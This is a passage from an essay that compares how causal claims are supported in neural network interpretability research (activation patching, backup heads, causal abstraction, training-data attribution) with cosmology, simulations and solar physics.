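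Wu and colleagues' main objection is that a test that removes the disconnected part would also reject h₃, the sound direction in the small example. The removal reduces h₃ to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This calculation is mistaken, because the patching formula requires a vector of length 1 and this one has length 0.45. With the correct length, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the test doesn't reject h₃. It doesn't reject the suspect direction either, since removing that direction's disconnected part leaves the same vector. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

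The disagreement is partly about how to describe the hidden layer. Let u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and w = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The output is then

y = √2u − √2w + h₃.

On every ordinary input u equals w, so their contributions cancel. Patching along the suspect direction changes only u, so the contributions no longer cancel, just as preventing pregnancy by other means would reveal the birth control pill's direct effect on thrombosis. On this description u is a cause of the output, and Wu and colleagues don't consider its discovery an illusion. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent in the small example, but find it implausible that so many feed-forward modules in real networks contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly.

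Either way, the patch doesn't support the claim that the network uses u to pass on its input. The input's effects through u and w cancel, so u can't explain why the network gives different answers to different inputs. Patching the whole component as well as the direction is a useful check, because it changes both directions in any pair that cancels this way.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, raise the more general difficulty that a causal model specifies what follows from an intervention on a variable, but not which actions in the world count as that intervention. In their example, Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A also changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too. When he finds an action that sets B to 5 and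 leaves A unchanged, she declares her prediction confirmed. The prediction would have been confirmed even if B caused A, because she accepted only actions that left A unchanged.

They prove that this circle is hard to avoid. One might reasonably want a rule for matching actions to interventions to meet four requirements:

- An action that has the predicted results of an intervention counts as that intervention.
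- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions the modeller considers.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables, beyond those the model allows, does not count.

If an action changes the data, any rule that meets all four requirements will match it to an intervention exactly when the results agree with the model. No experiment can then refute a model that fits the ordinary observations. To avoid this, one has to give up a requirement. For example, one can insist that every action be an intervention that cuts its target off from its usual causes, much as Woodward does in M1, and reject the model if no such intervention explains the results.

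In a network, researchers know which numbers a patch overwrote, but they may not know whether overwriting them reversed the position of the name. A researcher who accepted that description only when the answer changed could never find evidence against it. Distributed alignment search is close to being circular in this way, because it chooses a direction for its success in changing answers. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the direction on one set of prompts and testing it on others. Wu and colleagues criticise another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, for searching for a direction with a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. A direction found that way may only make the network return whatever answer the other prompt would have produced.

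### States that no prompt produces

In the three-unit network, every input produces hidden units of the form (x, 0, x), so no input produces (3, 2, 1), the result of the suspect patch. The same is true of (1, 0, 5), the result of patching h₃. Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions, by construction, create only states that inputs can produce. When a researcher replaces a whole activation, this holds for the copied value, but the patched run combines that value with others from a different prompt, and there may be no input that produces the combination.

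*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures how far three common methods push a network from its usual states. The first shifts an activation by the average difference between two groups of prompts, the second uses a sparse autoencoder (a separate network trained to split activations into simpler features), and the third is distributed alignment search. The paper compares activations using the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. With all three methods, the altered activations lay further from natural ones than two samples of natural activations lay from each other. This was true even of the simple shift, although such shifts often change the network's answers as intended.

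An activation can count as a cause even if the patch that shows this puts the network in an unnatural state. The barometer experiment also depends on an unnatural state, a barometer nailed to a low reading on a day of high pressure. But a patching result may not explain the network's ordinary behaviour. Suppose an activation stays between 0 and 5 on every prompt, and a later component responds to it only above 10. A patch that sets the activation to 12 will change the output, so the activation does affect the output at that value. But this effect plays no part in the network's response to any prompt. Hitchcock and Woodward give a similar example, in which we learn little about ordinary watering from the damage done by a high-pressure hose.

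How serious this problem is depends on the replacement. Copying a whole activation from a closely matched prompt at least ensures that the component's own value is one the network produces. Replacing an activation with zeros doesn't ensure this, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* recommends against it except for components whose normal resting value is zero. Researchers can also move an activation partway towards its new value and check whether the output changes gradually. A sudden jump outside the natural range would be a warning, though a smooth change wouldn't prove that the patched state resembles an ordinary one.

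### Backup components

A patch can also miss a cause. Suppose heads A and B are both active, and the logit difference is 2 higher when either or both are active than when neither is. Switching off one head then changes nothing, but switching off both lowers the logit difference by 2. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* argues that studies that change one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

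Woodward's definition of a direct cause can identify components that have backups, because it allows other variables to be held at chosen values while X changes. His remedy for the geneticists' backup genes also applies here. If a researcher keeps B switched off, varying A changes the logit difference by 2, and varying B with A switched off reveals B's effect. Finding no effect in a single patch therefore shows only that the component makes no difference while its backups are working.

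In the circuit for identifying indirect objects, a head's measured effect can depend on which other heads are active. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched each backup name mover head, with and without the regular name mover heads, and measured how much the logit difference fell. One backup head's contribution grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the regular heads were disabled. Another lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact network but raised it by 0.24 when the regular heads were disabled.

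Three other heads that Wang and colleagues had classified as backups made almost the same contribution either way, with a change of at most 0.02. The label "backup" can therefore cover heads that respond differently to the same experiment. This doesn't show that the three heads were misclassified by Wang and colleagues, whose experiments disabled heads by substituting averages over many prompts, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from individual altered prompts.

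The remedy requires knowing which components might be backups. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Researchers can feasibly test every pair in a network this small, but not every combination. Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads together because they already suspected these heads did the same job. A researcher without such a hypothesis might never try the right combination.

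Activation patching can also miss an early step in a causal chain. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, patching an early component may leave the output unchanged even though that component affects a later one, which in turn affects the output.

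Earlier researchers found a feature in the language model Pythia 70M that helps to continue numbered lists, so that "4" follows "3". Their circuit left out whatever produced this feature, because they kept only components with a large enough effect on the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* instead takes the feature's own activation as the effect to explain. This reveals a chain in which features that detect particular numbers lead to features that detect sequences of numbers, and then to features that detect increasing sequences. Woodward's account allows an internal activation to be Y, because it does not require the effect to be the network's final answer.

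### Effects that depend on other components

Suppose patching an attention head raises the logit difference by 0.5. If we use this number to predict what happens when other parts of the circuit change, we assume that the effect will stay the same. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time can leave this assumption untested.

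Suppose head A's output feeds head B, and describe each output by a single number, a or b. Suppose also that the connection is affine (b = ma + c for fixed m and c), for example b = 2a, and that on the original prompt a is 1 and b is 2. If we patch A, B recalculates and the pair stays on the line b = 2a. If we patch B, A keeps its value of 1, so the pair stays on the line a = 1. Single patches therefore reach only these two lines in the plane of possible pairs.

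Now compare two hypotheses about how the heads determine the logit difference. One is y = a + b. The other adds the term (a − 1)(b − 2a), which is zero everywhere on both lines:

| What is patched | a | b | y = a + b | y = a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A only | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| B only | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| A and B | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

No amount of single patching can distinguish these hypotheses, but one joint patch can.

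The same reasoning shows how much single patches can miss. A general cubic formula in a and b has 10 adjustable coefficients. Along one line it reduces to a cubic in one variable, which has 4. Two crossing lines provide 7 constraints rather than 8 because they share a point, so 3 of the 10 dimensions (30 per cent) remain undetermined. With five heads, a cubic has 56 coefficients and five lines through a common point provide 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 constraints, so single patches miss 40 of the 56 dimensions (71.4 per cent). These percentages measure how many alternatives remain open within a chosen set of formulas, not the probability that a circuit explanation is wrong.

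Real connections are seldom exactly affine. Kadu and colleagues prove that for two idealised heads linked by normalisation, which rescales an activation, single patches miss only terms of degree 5 or more. If the heads are linked by a softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, single patches miss no polynomial terms.

They also examined 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models. Single patches always detected every cubic term to some degree, but the term corresponding to (a − 1)(b − 2a) was often much harder to detect. In 171 of the runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patches than under single ones. They chose this analysis after collecting the runs, so the result needs confirmation on new data.

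A direct test requires four measurements. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when the researcher sets A's output to u and B's to v, and let 0 stand for each head's original output. The change in B's effect when A changes is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

In the example, the simple hypothesis gives 8 − 5 − 6 + 3 = 0, so B's effect does not depend on A. The other hypothesis gives 6 − (−3) − 6 + 3 = 6, so it does. Single patches generally don't supply the first two measurements in each calculation, because the network recalculates B whenever A changes.

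Kadu and colleagues applied this test to the circuit for indirect objects, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover head as B. Changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover head's effect by a median of only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. The median covers 31 runs on three prompts, and each run's value is a root mean square over 256 combinations of outputs. The largest change in a run was typically 17.4 per cent, so the effect could vary much more in particular states.

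They then set limits in advance for a repetition on 24 new prompts from eight templates, and the results stayed within the limits for every template. One limit allowed changes of up to 1 per cent of the full range of the name mover head's effect, or roughly 6.5 per cent of the typical effect, based on the earlier runs. They had also planned a comparison with heads that have no known role in the circuit, but most of the values for those heads were too close to numerical noise for the comparison to give an answer. They therefore still describe the result as exploratory.

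The test also leaves out the main way the heads interact. According to Wang and colleagues, S-inhibition heads change which name the name mover heads attend to and copy. Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover head's output, so the S-inhibition head could not change it. Their result therefore concerns how the rest of the network combines the two outputs. It suggests that the two effects are nearly additive for this pair of heads in GPT-2 small.

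Vaidyanathan and colleagues found much larger interactions in the same circuit by changing the whole background. Patching the most important name mover head from an altered prompt into the original run lowered the logit difference by 0.294. Patching the same head from the original prompt into the altered run raised it by 2.575. The head therefore has a much larger effect when the rest of the network is processing the altered prompt. This doesn't contradict Kadu and colleagues, who changed one other head and kept the original prompt.

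Groups of heads also interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disabling the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is working, but lower it by about 1.1 when the circuit is disabled. Whether those heads help the network therefore depends on the state of the circuit.

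Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report such interactions rather than try to eliminate them. This seems right, since an effect that depends on circumstances, like the fertiliser's, has to be reported with those circumstances. They also prove that an interaction must be small if the two prompts produce similar activations and the rest of the network responds almost linearly between them. In a grammar task where the prompts differed by one word, the two patching directions ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. In an indirect-object task where the altered prompt contained three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509. A ranking of heads by importance can therefore depend heavily on the choice of altered prompt.

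### More than one explanation of the same network

Even if a researcher measures every effect correctly, several explanations may fit the results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed the tests of causal abstraction for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. This resembles parameter degeneracies in cosmology, where different combinations of parameter values fit the same observations.

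Some of these alternatives may be compatible. If two circuits can each produce the behaviour alone, both are sufficient for it, and the network may have a backup. Two algorithms may also describe the same calculation in more or less detail. They conflict only if they imply different results for the same intervention. In the earlier example of adding three numbers, a single patch was enough to tell whether an activation held the sum of the first two or of the last two.

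This way of deciding works only if both explanations describe the same activation, encoded in the same way. Geiger and colleagues proposed causal abstraction to stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories unconnected with a network's internal workings. Applying it requires an alignment map, a rule for translating between the network's activations and the variables of the simpler explanation. The definition doesn't limit how complicated this rule can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently powerful map can match any network to any algorithm.

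The network that adds three numbers shows roughly how this might happen. Suppose an activation still contains all three inputs, 1, 3 and 5. A complicated rule could read them out, calculate 1 + 3 and present the result as the variable S. When the test requires S to be 9, the rule could replace the activation with the one the network would produce for 9, 0 and 5, and the output would be 14, as predicted. Another rule could do the same for 3 + 5. Both explanations would pass, but the rules would be doing the additions that the explanations attribute to the network.

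Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, such as directions and rotations. They justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features as directions in activation space. Sutter and colleagues point out that the hypothesis is an assumption about networks and not part of causal abstraction. They see no principled way to decide, without that assumption, how complex a map to accept in return for a better match.

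The assumption seems reasonable as long as researchers state it and look for evidence that does not come from the same patches. It won't remove every ambiguity, since the suspect direction in Makelov and colleagues' network was also linear. Méloux and colleagues mention another approach, requiring an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. In studying indirect objects, for instance, Wang and colleagues checked what the name mover heads copied and where they attended, and predicted errors on new sentences. An explanation that merely fitted the patching results would be less likely to pass all of these checks.

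### Stating assumptions and error rates

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose matching each claim to the kind of evidence behind it. Observing activations can show that they vary with the network's behaviour. Patching can support claims about how an edit changes some measure of behaviour, such as the average probability of a word, over a set of prompts. They argue that, without controlled supervision, researchers largely cannot verify claims about what would have happened on the same prompt under an intervention nobody performed. This seems too strong when the edit is fully specified, because a researcher can usually rerun the prompt with that edit. It is more convincing when the intervention is a change to a concept, such as making the network represent a request as less polite, and nobody knows which activations to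 overwrite.

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers that used different methods. None had a section setting out its identification assumptions, which are the assumptions that connect a measurement to a causal conclusion. Many treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without explaining why it would be. In a second check, two people reviewed 30 papers and found the same pattern, although the exact counts depended on how they applied the criteria. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, how their method identifies the cause, and what it assumes. They also want authors to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For a patch along a direction, authors could state the assumption that the network normally uses that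 direction, then patch the whole component to check.

The remaining uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of prompts and patches. Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, requires a researcher to specify which prompts and interventions a score should cover, and then calculates how far the measured average may be from the true one. Under the simplest formula, 738 cases are enough for a precision of 5 percentage points, but only if the researcher fixes that number in advance. Checking the results as they come in raises the number to about 4,200 under Asiaee's simplest correction, which divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points. A more efficient version takes account of how much the scores vary, and reduced the number of cases by a factor of 10 to 30 in several of Asiaee's tests.

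The choice of interventions can matter more than the sample size. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and tested simplified versions of it by swapping some internal values between two images. One simplified version gave the same answer as the original network 99.0 per cent of the time when each value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 68.9 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. Each figure is correct for its swapping rate, so reporting either one without that rate would be misleading.

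Asiaee also states that the method estimates a chosen score and cannot establish that an explanation captures the network's causal structure. In the results for indirect objects, for example, restoring the activations of a 13-head circuit recovered an average of 97.2 per cent of the original logit difference, and 357 cases were enough to certify that the true average was at least 95 per cent. A three-head circuit recovered 96.4 per cent and met the same standard after 840 cases. Certification gives both circuits a reliable error rate, but it doesn't show which better describes how the network finds the name.

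## Where the comparison between cosmology and neural networks helps and where it fails

Being able to intervene is only part of what makes a causal claim secure. Researchers can patch a network thousands of times and still not know which of two circuits better describes how it finds a name. Cosmologists cannot add a fourth type of neutrino to the early universe, but they have good grounds for saying that one would have led to more helium.

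Apparently nobody has published a comparison of causal claims in cosmology and neural network research, so the argument here is an inference from separate work on each. The closest thing to one is a footnote in which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare someone who studies a neural network to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can manipulate each atom at will.

### Five causal claims

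The table covers two causal claims about the universe and three about neural networks. For each claim, it shows whether the intervention is well defined, whether it is possible, whether anyone has performed it, and what we still have to assume. The claim about training concerns induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" occurs again, these heads make "B" more probable.

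| Claim | Is the intervention well defined? | Is it possible? | Has anyone performed it? | Main remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moon's gravity causes the tides | Yes, after choosing whether to change its mass or its distance | Perhaps not without also affecting the tides by another route | No | The law that holds for lead balls in a laboratory holds for the moon |
| More types of neutrino would have produced more helium | Yes, for neutrinos of the ordinary kind | Not by any known process | No | The calculation includes everything that mattered in the first minutes |
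| The output of the S-inhibition heads affects which name GPT-2 small prefers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other sentences of the same kind give similar results |
| That output represents the position of the repeated name | Only with a rule that links activations to positions | Yes, if the rule is right | Yes, if the rule is right | The rule is right, and the network normally uses this signal |
| Repetitive training text makes induction heads form sooner | Yes, after choosing what to do in place of training on that text | Yes | Yes in small models, rarely if ever in large ones | Large models respond to the text as small ones do |

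The intervention on the number of neutrino types in cosmology is better defined than the intervention on the position of a name in a neural network, even though the second is the only one researchers may have carried out. When it is unclear which variable a patch changes, repeating the patch doesn't make it clearer.

### What a second run adds to a calculation

On Woodward's account, the claims about helium and about the S-inhibition heads have the same form, since each compares the values of Y for two values of X. Cosmologists therefore don't need a special meaning of "cause" to make up for the missing experiment. However, Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference both with and without the patch, whereas astronomers can check the calculated amount of helium against observations only for three types of neutrino. For any other number, cosmologists have to rely on theory.

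But theory can only partly replace a second run, because a calculation includes only the processes that somebody put into it. A rerun includes the response of every component, even those nobody knows about. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads this way, and a calculation based on their first understanding of the circuit would have left those heads out.

Cosmologists can't check their predictions about a universe with four types of neutrino by observing one. If their calculation omits a process that also matters with three types, its prediction may disagree with the helium they measure. If the process matters only with four types, no observation of our universe would directly reveal the omission. Nobody has a reason to suspect such a process here, and well-tested physics leaves little room for one. Still, the cosmologists' claim depends on their having included every relevant process,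 whereas running a patched network doesn't require a complete list of them.

Theory has the advantage of generality. The helium formula holds for any reasonable values of the number of neutrino types, the neutron lifetime and the strength of gravity. A patch gives the result for one pair of prompts, and researchers have no comparable formula for predicting what the same patch would do with another pair.

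### Where the contrast misleads

*Mechanistic?* (2024) contrasts neural networks with the human brain on the ground that researchers can study networks rigorously by intervening on them. Researchers can indeed intervene, but this doesn't make networks an easy case, because they can change an activation without knowing what it represents. Cosmologists have the opposite problem with neutrinos. They understand what it would be for the early universe to contain more fast-moving particles, but they can't bring it about.

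Interventions on a network also come from outside it. A separate program issues the patching instruction, and a researcher supplies the prompts. Nothing is outside the universe, so the success of patching doesn't support causal claims about the universe's total state. But the claim about neutrinos and helium isn't about the total state, so contrasting "studying everything" with "studying one system" misidentifies the difficulty.

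Cosmology is also less cut off from experiment than the contrast implies. The helium calculation uses reaction rates and a neutron lifetime that physicists measured in laboratories. Yetman (2023), in *Annotated bibliography*, summarises a related 2020 argument by Evans and Thébault about the formation of elements inside stars. They hold that scientists can justify conclusions about things they can't reach or manipulate by checking one kind of inductive reasoning against other, independent kinds.

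Experimenters on networks also have to generalise, but they have less to rely on. The same law of gravity describes Cavendish's lead balls and the moon, so an experiment on the balls is evidence about the moon. No comparable law connects a circuit in GPT-2 small with whatever a much larger model does on the same task. To learn about the larger model, researchers have to study it directly, or find that several models of different sizes behave alike and hope that the pattern continues.

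Many claims about neural networks also rest on observation. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some feature of the text, such as whether a name has occurred twice, from a network's activations. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between information that can be read from activations in this way and information that the network uses. The paper is about latent reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps in their activations instead of writing them out in words. Claims about how these models reason often depend only on what can be read from their activations, so the paper tests these claims with patching and similar interventions.

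### Simulations that vary one parameter at a time

The closest thing to patching in cosmology is running a simulation twice with one setting changed. CAMELS is a large collection of simulations of how gas, stars and galaxies develop. *The CAMELS project* (2020) describes a "1P" ("one parameter") set of 61 simulations that share a random seed, which fixes where the early universe was slightly denser. The researchers vary six parameters, one at a time. One is the share of matter in the total density, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and another is how unevenly matter is distributed. The other four control how strongly exploding stars and black holes drive gas out of galaxies.

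A newer collection, *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (2026), has 26 parameters and pairs every simulation that includes gas with a dark-matter-only simulation that starts from the same initial conditions. Comparing the two simulations in a pair resembles ablation, because it shows what changes when ordinary matter and all its physics are missing. *Cosmological back-reaction of baryons on dark matter in the CAMELS simulations* (2026) uses the original six-parameter 1P set to study how ordinary matter affects dark matter.

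These are setting interventions, and they raise several of the problems that arise in patching:

- **What to hold fixed.** If space is flat, the shares of matter and dark energy have to add up to one. Raising matter from 0.3 to 0.4 then lowers dark energy from 0.7 to 0.6. Holding dark energy at 0.7 instead would give space a curvature. Either way, something besides the matter changes.
- **Interactions.** Suppose exploding stars remove gas that would otherwise feed a black hole. The effect of the black hole then depends on how strong the explosions are, and simulations that vary one parameter at a time may miss this, just as patching one head at a time can. CAMELS therefore also has a set of 1,000 simulations in which all six parameters vary together.
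- **What a parameter means.** The physical meaning of the settings for exploding stars and black holes depends on which model of galaxy formation the simulation uses. Doubling "the strength of the explosions" is a precise instruction to a program, but it is less clear what change in a real galaxy would correspond to it.

The last of these is the cosmological counterpart of not knowing what an activation represents. Cosmologists have the advantage of well-understood variables when they study neutrinos and the density of matter, but much less so when they study the processes inside galaxies.

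Chaos creates a further difficulty. According to *Chaos and Variance in (Simulations of) Galaxy Formation* (2019), tiny differences between runs can grow when galaxies merge, until quantities such as a galaxy's stellar mass differ by as much as a factor of two, sometimes for more than a billion years. If a cosmologist changes one parameter and a simulated galaxy ends up with 30 per cent more stars, the change may well have produced the difference in that run, but a trivial change elsewhere might have produced one just as large. Using the same random seed doesn't prevent this. Cosmologists have to average over many galaxies, or compare the difference with the spread among runs with only trivial changes.

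### Acting on a model and acting on the thing itself

Even if a cosmologist deals with all of this and finds that stronger explosions leave simulated galaxies with fewer stars, what she has learned about real galaxies depends on how closely the simulation resembles them. Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, holds that someone experiments on a system only if she intervenes on it and observes it, mainly to learn how it reacts. A cosmologist who reruns a CAMELS simulation does not intervene on any real galaxy. Beisbart concludes that simulations aren't experiments but can model possible ones.

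*Why computer simulations are not inferences* argues instead that simulations are surrogate experiments, which researchers knowingly perform on a different kind of system from the one they want to study because the two are usefully connected. Which description is better makes little difference for cosmology, because under either one cosmologists need a further reason to think that real galaxies would respond as the simulated ones do.

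The philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy questions how often they have such a reason. In a 2019 talk to the German Physical Society, she argued that cosmological simulations show what could be or could have been the case, not what is or was. Her 2007 paper, *Learning from a simulated universe*, gives grounds for this caution. It describes path dependency, meaning that a simulation's form depends on choices its builders made along the way, and plasticity, roughly how easily they can adjust it to fit the data. She argues that making a simulation more realistic makes it harder to confirm by observation. Each added process brings settings that modellers can adjust, so a good fit becomes easier to achieve and is weaker evidence for the simulation.

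Agreement between simulations isn't enough to answer her. Smeenk and Gallagher (2020) argue in *Validating the Universe in a Box* that several different simulations can give similar results without being right, partly because it is hard to follow what happens inside them. They propose testing the programs to isolate possible sources of error and reduce them one by one.

An interventionist counterfactual states what would have happened, not just what could have happened. Ruphy's description therefore fits a simulation whose treatment of black holes is largely the modellers' choice. It seems too cautious for the helium calculation, which is much simpler and uses inputs that physicists measured independently. Cosmologists can reasonably use that calculation to say what a fourth type of neutrino would have done.

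If a claim is about the network itself, researchers who patch the network don't need to argue from a model to its target. They overwrite an activation in GPT-2 small and record what GPT-2 small does, which meets Beisbart's conditions. GPT-2 small consists of certain weights and a procedure for using them, so any computer that carries out the procedure with those weights is running GPT-2 small, not just simulating it. The same isn't true of a universe. McCabe (2018) argues in *Universe creation on a computer* that a digital simulation of a universe is only a physical process in the parts of a computer and doesn't bring that universe into existence.

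The distinction depends on the question, not the kind of program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes that Herbert Simon anticipated in 1969 that people would run simulations to study the simulations themselves. If someone wants to know how the CAMELS program behaves, changing a setting and rerunning it is as direct a test as patching. But if someone patches GPT-2 small to learn about language models in general, or about the brain, the network becomes a model of something else, and there is again a gap between the model and what it represents.

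### Whether patching is only calculation

One objection is that activation patching is not an experiment. A network's weights are known, and its output follows from the weights and the prompt by arithmetic, so anyone with enough time could work out the result of a patch with pencil and paper. On this view, patching a network is no more an intervention on the world than changing a number in a sum.

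Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments* that simulations using random numbers, like other simulations, can produce knowledge only by drawing conclusions from the assumptions people built into them. If that is true of a simulated galaxy, it might seem even more obviously true of a neural network, where every step is explicit.

The objection is correct that the result of a fully specified patch follows from the weights. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, the result of any laboratory experiment also follows from those laws and the exact starting conditions, and we don't usually conclude that the experimenter failed to intervene. Woodward's conditions concern what depends on what, so they can be met even when the result is predictable in principle.

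Running a neural network is also a physical process, in which a computer stores numbers in memory and uses them in a definite order. One could solve the equations of a simple network backwards to find an early activation from a later one, much as one can calculate the moon's mass from the tides. But if a researcher overwrites the later activation during a run, the earlier one doesn't change. The direction of causation comes from how the computer carries out the calculation, so patching an activation affects only later steps.

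Beisbart and Norton's point also has different consequences in the two cases. The assumptions in a simulation of galaxies may be false of real galaxies, so a correct deduction from them can lead to a false conclusion about the universe. GPT-2 small's weights are part of the network itself, not assumptions about it. If the computer works properly and the researcher has patched the intended activation, the output must be what the network would produce under that patch.

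Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply more broadly that interpretability is a natural science with unusual objects, which are both artificial and formal. Other natural scientists look for mathematics that describes what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers start with a complete mathematical description and use observation and experiment to understand it. They can know every weight without knowing which features the network picks out or how it will treat unfamiliar inputs, so they propose and refute hypotheses about these things, as other scientists do.

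This answer seems good, but it concedes a limit on what patching can test. An experiment at a particle collider can show that a law of physics is wrong. Patching is an experiment in Woodward's sense, but it can only test someone's explanation of a network's weights. It can't show that the weights or the network's basic equations are wrong.

### Training data and the circuits it produces

Patching a finished network can't show why it has the circuits it has. They formed during training, which adjusted the network's weights to predict a huge quantity of text. The claim that a certain kind of text produced a certain circuit is about the network's history, and the obvious test is to retrain the network without that text.

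Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads in four small language models from the Pythia family, with between 14 and 160 million parameters. They first estimated how much each training sample had contributed to a head, using

influence of z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f,

where L(z) is the model's prediction error on sample z, f measures how the head behaves, and H describes how the error curves as the head's weights change. ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to those weights. The formula estimates what would happen to the head if the sample counted for slightly more in training, without anyone training the model again. It has the same role as attribution patching, which predicts the effect of a patch, or a cosmologist's calculation of the effect of an extra neutrino.

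Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a high influence score doesn't by itself show that a sample is a cause. They therefore retrained the models through the period in which the heads form, keeping the original random seeds and order of the data. In some runs they prevented the model from learning from the most influential samples, which made up at most 10 per cent of the total. In others they inserted extra copies of those samples. They did the same with samples chosen at random. Removing any text leaves the model with less to learn from, so this comparison separates that effect from the effect of removing the influential samples in particular.

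Removing the influential samples made the heads form later or more weakly, and adding extra copies made them form sooner. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as computer markup, tables of data and strings of nonsense that repeat the same few letters. This makes sense because the heads continue repeated patterns. Chen and colleagues also generated artificial text with similar patterns. Adding it raised a standard score for induction heads by about 10 to 16 per cent by the end of the training period they studied. In the smallest model, the score rose from 0.432 to 0.485.

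But the induction heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed or duplicated the influential samples. In one test, they still developed when the model learned from only 5 per cent of the samples in the period. The influential text therefore affected when the heads formed, but probably not whether they formed. The model can learn the same thing from other text, though more slowly, so the case resembles a network with backup components. Saying that this text produced the circuit is misleading if it implies that the circuit would never have formed without it.

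The same experiment is weaker evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. Chen and colleagues found that this ability improved when the heads formed sooner and worsened when they formed later, and they describe this as direct causal evidence. But changing the training text is not a clean intervention on the heads. Repetitive text might also improve in-context learning through other components, which would violate Woodward's condition M2. Chen and colleagues allow that hidden confounders are possible. They also cite a 2025 study by Crosbie and Shutova in which disabling induction heads made models worse at learning from a few examples in the prompt. That study avoids this problem because it intervened on the heads themselves, and the two kinds of evidence together are stronger than either alone.

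Chen and colleagues also applied their formula to two larger models, with about one and seven billion parameters, but did not retrain them because of the cost. The formula had worked in smaller models, but no second training run checked it in these two. Extending it to them is like extending Cavendish's results with lead balls to the moon, except that no established law justifies the extension. The larger of the two has about 44 times as many parameters as the largest model they retrained, and the leading companies' models are far more expensive to train than either. Someone could in principle retrain such a model without some of its data, but in practice most claims about what produced its behaviour will have to rest on smaller models and on observation.

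### The sun's corona as a third case

Space physicists, like cosmologists, can't intervene on what they study, but they have many examples to compare. The corona, the sun's outer atmosphere, has a temperature of at least a million degrees, about 200 times that of the layer below it. In *Causality and Scientific Inquiry*, Asgari-Targhi, Asgari-Targhi and colleagues (2026) use the question of what heats the corona to compare two ways of investigating causes. One theory of the heating is that magnetic field lines become twisted and braided, then release energy as they break and reconnect. The other is that waves travel up along the field lines and release their energy in the corona.

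An earlier study compared 48 magnetically active regions of the sun. The hotter regions tended to have more magnetic flux, a measure of the total field passing through them. They were also more likely to contain places where new magnetic field was emerging or opposite fields were cancelling out, both of which release energy. These correlations do not establish that reconnection heats the corona. Some regions without these complex structures were still at one to three million degrees, and some regions with them were cooler. A strong magnetic field could also be a confounder, since it might supply energy to waves as well as to reconnection. The 48 regions give physicists a range of natural variation that cosmologists lack when they study the number of neutrino types, but the magnetic fields were not randomly assigned.

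The alternative is to model the physics. One of the equations Asgari-Targhi and colleagues give is

∂B/∂t = ∇ × (v × B) + D,

which relates the change in the magnetic field B to the velocity v of the hot gas and to a term D for losses caused by electrical resistance. Together with equations for the motion of the gas, it allows physicists to calculate how waves become turbulent and how much heat they release. Some results of these models agree with observations of the sun.

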